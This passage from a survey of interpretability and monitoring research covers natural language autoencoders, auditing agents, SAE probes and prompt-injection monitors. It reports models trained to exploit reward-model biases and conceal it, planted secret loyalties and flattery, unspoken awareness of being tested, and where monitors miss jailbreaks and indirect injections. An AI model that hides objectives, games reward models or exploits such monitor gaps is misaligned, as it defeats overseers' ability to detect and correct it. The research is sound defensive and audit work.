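The score also measures only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. To learn whether the model uses the feature, a researcher has to remove or amplify it and watch the output. Labels based on a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. Features from models with random weights can also score well, as the previous section described. A low score can mean that the feature has no simple meaning, that the language model wrote a poor label, or that the scoring model misapplied a good one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* addresses this problem by adapting the tests to need no written label, and compares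 the resulting scores with human judgements.

### Finding circuits

Automated circuit search replaces patching connections one by one with fast estimates of their effects, and keeps the connections whose estimates are above a cutoff. A person still chooses the task, the prompts, the measure of success and the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues found that different settings can produce almost entirely different circuits.

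The program also does not explain the connections it returns. Attribution graphs partly address this by using SAE features as components, so each node comes with a label. They estimate how much each feature contributed to one answer. The explanation depends on the labels as well as the search, and one wrong label can make a correct graph misleading.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

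An NLA writes a new description for each activation instead of using a fixed dictionary. A program puts the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer that produced the activation, estimates the original activation from the snippets.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

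L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text, R(z) is the reconstruction and E is the average over many activations and texts. The reconstruction score is

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.24, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

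The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts that lead to the best reconstructions more likely.

These formulas don't require readable English. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This preparation alone gives a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4, but the verbalizer starts by imitating another model's guesses about what activations contain, which introduces a bias that nobody has measured. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main training then took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

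A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a reader learns anything, so the researchers also wrote five tests with known answers. In one, the model sees about 30 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks either the right option in every question or a wrong one in every question, and a grader checks whether the NLA's text reveals which. Scores on the five tests rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test. A language model that read the original prompt would probably do well on all five, so the tests can compare NLAs but can't show that an NLA beats reading the transcript.

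### Findings in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

The audit's best-supported finding is why the model unexpectedly replied in Russian and other languages, because the researchers located the faulty training data. They also checked the clue from the NLA in five conversations, each with a different language. References to the language of the reply appeared well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The prompt that led to the Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

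In another case the model received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. The texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

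In the audit, researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, ran the NLA on them, and flagged the transcript if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the resulting texts. According to Anthropic, this flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

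These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one text in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If only one text in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would still flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. The rule can also miss awareness that is explicit in the transcript. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the model's words, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage that expressed suspicion.

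Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were within noise. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model put the chance of a test at 20%.

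### Agents that use NLAs

Since NLA descriptions are plain text, another language model can read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps, use the descriptions to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained this version for an earlier paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known grading errors.

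Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools won less than 3%. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, ran the NLA over it and found text about "known reward model biases". Agents using SAEs found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the broader concept of reward model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the SAE on general text, and automatic labelling can't name a concept the SAE hasn't learned.

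The gain is real but limited, since agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read, and an NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. They also changed the grading rules to add credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. This is reasonable, but it favours tools that read internals. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the fictional study, plain search worked well and the NLA brought no benefit.

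### Testing for invented text

The main objection to natural language autoencoders (NLAs) is that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Someone can point out a man in a crowd as "the doctor in the red hat" even if he is a plumber. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction rewards only this kind of identification.

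Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims that the NLA made about the input text, and many were false. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly gave the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. To check whether the two models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the NLA's explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

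These checks cover only claims about the input, which a reader can verify anyway. The error rate is unknown for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason to use an NLA.

An outside test found the same weakness. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of one released NLA to test which of two texts gave a reconstruction closer to a given activation. The NLA's text for that activation gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with a text from another conversation. But when the alternative was the same text with one claim changed to something false, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is compatible with chance.

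One weakness of the test is that Denamganaï treated the NLA's original text as true, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat good reconstruction as a reason to rely on a single sentence from an NLA.

Longer training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as growing. The paper's remedy, Flow-NLA, scores a text by the whole range of activations that would fit it instead of a single reconstruction. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it curbed the growth in false claims and kept the gains in usefulness.

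*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed twelve NLA training runs on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper, so this isn't an outside check. Every test score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. A team that chose the version with the best reconstruction score could therefore deploy a less useful tool.

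Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. The judge made the texts vague when it was used throughout training, so they applied it only for the last 50 steps. They also tried to reduce the work of reading long transcripts by averaging activations over a window of neighbouring tokens and describing each average once. Averaging made it easier to spot facts that the model had invented over a whole passage, unless the window was longer than the passage. It made a secret word harder to find, because the word appeared mainly at a single token. An engineer therefore has to know roughly how many tokens a signal spans before choosing the window size.

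### What auditing agents find on their own

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of planted behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in Llama 3.3 70B, one per model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

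| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each of the three best tools has a helper model write many varied prompts and returns all the answers. None of them reads activations. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat alone, so most of the gain came from automating the choice of prompts.

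Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on easy targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker training against confessing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

Agents using only chat could find behaviours that show up in ordinary replies. They found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, they found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41, so a tool with a lower average can still find cases that another misses.

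A tool could also produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues attributed this to agents using the tool too little, failing to separate useful output from noise, or failing to form the right hypothesis from the evidence they saw. Testing a tool by itself is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will use it in an automated audit.

Planted behaviours may also make interpretability tools look more effective than they are, because the extra training leaves unusual traces in the activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that arose naturally. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 replies when the parameters were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 after an agent renamed them "a" and "b".

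The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, half of them true, each predicting that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims from the transcript, with or without an interpretability tool. NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) all failed to help, changing AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting the researchers tried. NLA texts usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

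Three of the four researchers also worked on the NLA paper, which makes the negative result more credible. The test is narrow, though, because anyone with access to the model could try the edit and see what happens. Auditors most want help where there is no such simple check, as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked whether NLAs had been needed in four of the original case studies, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that NLAs mainly helped researchers choose between plausible explanations, a kind of work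 for which single claims are least reliable.

### Where people still read transcripts

In these projects, people read mostly to calibrate the automated parts. Karvonen and colleagues found that deciding which behaviours were worth investigating took the most manual effort. With written instructions alone, the screening model picked dull, repetitive cases, so the researchers reviewed its choices over many rounds and built a pool of 185 examples for it to follow.

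For the NLA measure of test awareness, two researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97%. The measure also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the researchers read both. Both conversations were about designing evaluations, so the references to testing were accurate but didn't show that the model thought it was being tested.

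The same team graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the automated grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then used the final instructions, unchanged, to grade every run. Because the researchers had tuned the grader on those 22 reports, its agreement with them there can't establish how well it grades new ones. They could have measured that with a separate set of hand-graded reports, which would have taken little extra work.

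### What an automated pipeline should log

When a model does the interpreting, a reviewer can trace an error only if the pipeline has kept the intermediate steps:

| Step | What to log | Errors this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Generating data | Original example, rewriting prompt, model version, judge's verdict | Rewritten attacks that are no longer harmful |
| Searching for designs | Every candidate, seed and score, including scores hidden from the search | Gains from luck or faulty scoring |
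| Labelling features | Passages behind the label, test passages, each prediction | Labels that pass only easy tests |
| Running an NLA | NLA version, layer, token positions, every text it wrote | Selective quotation, or a sample that missed the key passage |
| Grading | Exact question, grader version, each verdict, human corrections | A changed standard between runs |
| Investigating with an agent | Every tool call, output and experiment, including failures | Evidence that the agent saw and ignored |

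Karvonen and colleagues kept records close to this standard. They set one yes-or-no question before each investigation and used it to grade every reply. They also saved each edited prompt with its outputs, so anyone who doubts an explanation can rerun the experiments behind it.

Logs of flagged cases don't include the cases the pipeline missed, so people also need to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If they read 300 and find no missed case, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one. For behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, a sample of that size is almost useless, so the team has to plant test cases with known answers and count how many the pipeline finds.

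## Testing benefit against strong baselines

An automated audit may not be worth running even if it finds most of its planted test cases, because a simpler method might find as many. The measured benefit of a method is how much it reduces expected loss compared with the best simpler method, when both have the same false-positive rate and use the same data and budget. This measurement needs a confidence interval, because either method can do better by chance in a small test.

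For a monitor, the expected loss per request is

p·M·c₁ + (1 − p)·F·c₂ + r

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, M is the false-negative rate, F is the false-positive rate, c₁ is the cost of a missed attack, c₂ is the cost of a false alarm and r is the running cost. If two monitors have the same F and r, only the first term differs.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack costs $500, and a new probe lowers the false-negative rate from 40% to 35%. The probe catches 50 more attacks per million requests, saving $25,000. If it also raises the false-positive rate by half a percentage point, it adds almost 5,000 false alarms, which at $5 each cancel nearly all of the savings.

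An engineer can get a confidence interval for the difference in detection rate by running both monitors on the same test prompts and counting the disagreements. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the new probe catches 100 that the baseline misses, and the baseline catches 50 that the probe misses. The probe's detection rate is 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 7.4 points. With 100 attacks and the same proportions, the interval is about −2.5 to 12.5 points, so the test can't show that the probe is better.

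Equal data means that if the probe learns from 1,000 labelled prompts, the engineer also uses them to train or tune the baseline. The budget includes working time, because if someone spends a week on the probe and an hour on the baseline's prompt, the result may reflect only the difference in effort.

### Fair baselines

For detection, candidate baselines include word counts, a linear probe on raw activations, a trained text classifier and a language model prompted to judge each request. An engineer has to try several, because the fair baseline is the one that works best on validation data.

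For steering, the simplest baseline is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. Other baselines are fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, and a simple steering vector. Some users will try to override a prompt, so a team that needs to protect against this should include such attempts in the test.

When the goal is discovery, nobody can label examples in advance because nobody knows what they are looking for. The baselines are other ways to look for surprises, such as searching the text, asking a language model to read a sample, or running a simple classifier over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

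*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and traces part of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders to differences in baselines and in the labels each method received. It grades evidence by the type of claim. For claims that a feature predicts something, a correlation on the training data is weak evidence, and a comparison with a relevant baseline on new data is moderate evidence. Strong evidence also requires equal access to labels, tests on different kinds of data, and checks that no test data leaked into training. For claims about steering, the review also considers whether the method damages other abilities and whether the effect lasts.

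### AxBench and later steering results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. It took 500 concepts per layer from published labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote most of the 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that react to the word alone.

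In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method steered it toward mentioning the concept. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion gives 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

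| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
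| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did poorly at both detection and steering, but much of the detection deficit came from the automatic labels used to choose the feature. When Wu and colleagues chose it using the training examples instead, detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas. Better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but among the worst at steering, so an engineer can't infer one ability from the other.

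The detection test was also fairly easy. Word counts, which use no activations, came within 0.03 of the best method, so small differences near the top of the table are weak evidence of which method would do best on harder text.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reversed the steering result. They labelled SAE features of Gemma 2 9B with user tags from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums by checking which features were active on posts with each tag. For each of 11 forums, they kept up to 50 of the best matches and ran AxBench's steering test on them. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

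Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, so the comparison with LoRA is not matched. Prompting scored higher with their simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. They also tested the SAEs only on subjects for which they had found a good feature. The result shows that AxBench underestimated what a well-chosen feature can do, but it gives no reason to replace prompting with feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

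Another 2026 result is consistent with AxBench. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language, which scores both the language and the relevance of the answer. A vector made from average activations scored 84.5, and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

If each SAE feature represents one concept, a probe that uses a few relevant features should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activation values. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. The paper used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

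For each task, a classifier was trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, each tuned over ten settings.

The researchers then imagined an engineer who tries every available method and deploys the one with the best AUC on validation data. They compared the deployed method's test AUC with and without SAE probes among the options. This "quiver of arrows" test measures what a method adds in practice. An SAE probe that does better on some tasks brings no benefit if the engineer can't tell in advance which tasks those are.

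With up to 1,024 training examples, the imaginary engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or making one class rare, but adding SAE probes still did not improve average performance. They also corrupted up to half of the labels. This made validation scores unreliable, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

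SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight datasets where the test prompts were of a different kind from the training prompts. In one task, a feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. The feature's label was accurate, but the feature represented the English phrase rather than the idea.

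Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of tasks, while those that took each feature's highest value over the prompt beat it on 19.6%. The researchers then added to the baselines an attention probe that used raw activations from every token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on limiting the baseline to the last token.

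The team had published preliminary results a few months before. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the final results as substantially more negative. The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), chose a single, obviously useful task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The harder test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmful-looking requests made harmless, for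 example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capitals.

A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on the harder set. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 features separated them well, but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks and sources. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

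To test whether the SAE discarded useful information, the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. On test prompts similar to the training data, their AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations. On the harder set, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the further training on chats. The lost information therefore mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor needs it most.

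A baseline with an AUC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so this task could not have shown a large SAE advantage. The researchers would have been encouraged if SAEs had come close to the baseline in a different way. Given the results of Wu, Kantamneni and others, they gave SAE research a lower priority.

### Testing on familiar sources

Kantamneni's and DeepMind's teams both found that performance can fall when the kind of test data changes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much of this drop an ordinary test misses. It combined 18 public datasets into 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads for the user, such as an email.

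Fomin trained linear probes on activations from four open models and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the training data includes prompts from every dataset. The stricter test leaves out each dataset in turn, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with the stricter test. Across the four models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

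Fomin attributes the drop to patterns peculiar to each dataset, which help a probe only on sources it has already seen. These patterns are especially easy to exploit when a dataset contains only one class. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, including a collection of Enron emails. A probe that recognises the format of an Enron email will label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from its activations 89% of the time, so the activations do contain information about the source. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets or removing the directions that identify them, and none closed the gap.

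An average over sources can also hide a complete failure. On a set of attacks delivered through software tool output, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9%, and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. An engineer should check results on each unseen source separately and not rely on a result from another model.

The stricter test gives mixed evidence on SAEs. Raw activations outperformed SAE features on Llama 3.1 8B (AUC of 0.912 against 0.838), but SAE features did better on the newer and larger Gemma 3 27B (accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3%). The 2025 finding that raw activations usually make better probes is therefore still a sensible starting assumption, but it does not hold for every model.

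### Comparing monitors at different false-positive rates

Fomin also compared the probe on Llama 3.1 8B with two of Meta's text-based monitors, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard. At its default threshold of 0.5, the probe caught more harmful requests, jailbreaks and indirect injections than PromptGuard 2, but it also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2.

The paper's appendix gives a matched comparison, in which Fomin raised the probe's threshold until its false-positive rate equalled each rival's. The last four columns give the share of attacks caught:

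| Monitor | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe, matched | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe, matched | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

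At a matched false-positive rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 beats the probe on jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction, and the probe leads only on harmful requests. This contradicts the claim in Fomin's introduction that the probe beats PromptGuard 2 on indirect attacks at matched rates. At 3.0%, the probe clearly beats LlamaGuard on everything except harmful requests. The better choice therefore depends on how many false alarms an organisation can accept and which attacks it expects.

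The probe can check for attacks delivered through tool output, an advantage that the table leaves out. Neither of Meta's monitors can do this, because they can't process descriptions of software tools. The probe caught 24.3% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and 87.9% at 3.0%.

PromptGuard 2's perfect score on extraction may be misleading, because every extraction prompt began with the same instruction to guard a secret password and the benchmark had no harmless prompts with that instruction. A monitor that detected only the instruction would also score 100%, but it would flag every customer of a service that used similar wording.

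A baseline can also look weak because of its prompt. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge prompts directly and tried four sets of instructions. With the plainest, the model caught 11% of indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Adding three worked examples raised detection to 46%, with 3.5% false positives. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93%, but the model also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. The probe caught 68% at about 3.5% false positives. That is 22 points more than the best usable prompt, the one with examples, whereas the lead over the plainest prompt was 57 points. A newer and larger judge might have narrowed the gap further, but it would cost more to run.

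### A probe that beats the model's own confidence

Some recent probes do beat a reasonable baseline. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied models that lose track of information in their own prompt. Each prompt assigned eight tasks to eight names, such as "baker: sweep, pilot: count", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the names. The assignments changed every time, so a model couldn't answer from its training data.

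They trained a linear probe to predict the right task from the activations and compared its prediction with the model's answer. If the two match, the score is the probe's confidence; otherwise, it is minus that confidence. For example, if the model answers "count" and the probe predicts "sweep" with a confidence of 0.8, the score is −0.8, a strong sign that the model is wrong.

Across 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring answers. Its AUC was 0.079 higher (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's, so the gain came from comparing the probe's reading with the answer.

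The advantage mostly held when the data changed. For six models, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the probe fixed and introduced new names and tasks, new filler text or a different amount of filler. The probe outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models under each change, with an average gain of 0.100 (interval 0.065 to 0.136). When they combined two changes, the probe still outperformed confidence on five models but did worse than confidence on the sixth.

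Predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the possible answers, was a stronger baseline than the model's confidence. The probe's AUC was only 0.025 higher than entropy's, with an interval of −0.025 to 0.078. Entropy also needs no labels, while the probe was trained on 400 labelled prompts. By the definition of measured benefit, the study doesn't show that the probe is better than entropy, and it doesn't compare the two on the changed data. Results also varied a lot by model, from a gain of 0.205 over entropy to a loss of 0.133, so the probe may well be worth having for some models.

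The researchers also used the probe to correct the model's mistakes, by steering the activations towards the probe's reading when it differed from the model's answer. Accuracy rose on all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, and steering along a random direction of the same length corrected far fewer errors. This is good evidence that the probe's direction affects the answer, but it doesn't show that steering is better than returning the probe's reading directly, which is the obvious baseline for a product.

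Even a strong baseline may be inadequate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes and SAEs both failed on artificial data when concepts appeared in combinations absent from training. So even if a method matches a linear probe, both may fail on an attack that combines familiar elements in a new way.

### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Nearly all of these comparisons begin with a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. If an engineer wants to detect flattery and has examples of it, a probe can learn directly from the activations. An SAE starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can't contain anything that the activations lack. If the engineer doesn't know what to look for, a probe can't help, but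 an SAE can provide a long list of candidates.

In an example from Peng and colleagues, an SAE trained on news headlines produced features for protests, economic inequality, "how to" questions and cats, among others. A researcher can then check which features predict how often people click, without thinking of each idea first. Similarly, the researchers who traced how Claude plans a rhyme did not need to guess "rabbit" in advance.

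SAEs have also helped researchers find faults in the data used for detection tests. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training their probes, and the linear probe still outperformed the SAE on the corrected test.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI writing. An SAE feature for full stops separated the two well because the AI texts were more likely to end with one. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. They concluded that simple methods could match the SAE. This shows that the baseline can find the flaw, but the researchers already knew about the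 flaw when they tried it. Someone without that hint might not have thought to look, or might have stopped too early.

Detection and discovery need different tests. A detection test has labelled cases, so an engineer can count errors at a fixed false-positive rate. A discovery test produces a list of possible findings, and should be judged by how many prove true, new and useful for a given amount of work. That work includes checking false leads, and a large dictionary of features produces many of them. If a researcher tests 16,000 features against an outcome that none of them predicts, about 800 will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so every finding needs confirmation on fresh data.

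A fair discovery test could give two groups the same number of hours to examine the same dataset or model, which would contain several hidden flaws. Both groups would have the ordinary tools, and one would also have the SAE. The benefit is the difference in confirmed findings, averaged over enough groups and flaws to give a useful confidence interval. The audits of models with planted behaviours come closest to this design, though they used agents instead of people. The best tools in those audits did not use activations. The audits don't show how well SAEs reveal flaws that arise by accident.

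A discovery can also turn into a detection task. Once a researcher has confirmed that a model reacts to some unexpected property, an engineer can collect examples of that property and train an ordinary probe to detect it. The SAE may already have been worth using, even if it isn't part of the deployed monitor.

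## Error rates and running costs of monitors in production

A monitor that beats every baseline in a test can still be unusable on live traffic. Test sets usually contain a large share of attacks (47% in Fomin's benchmark), while nearly all requests to a commercial service are harmless. With so few attacks, even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

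Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, which is about 100,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 10,000. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the work adds up as follows:

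| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% | 8,300 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 840 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 90 hours |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 15 hours |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the review would take one person more than four years. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would find nine more attacks but would not reduce the number of false alarms, so in this range the false-positive rate largely determines whether the monitor is usable.

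Tired reviewers also miss things. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares the problem with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout.

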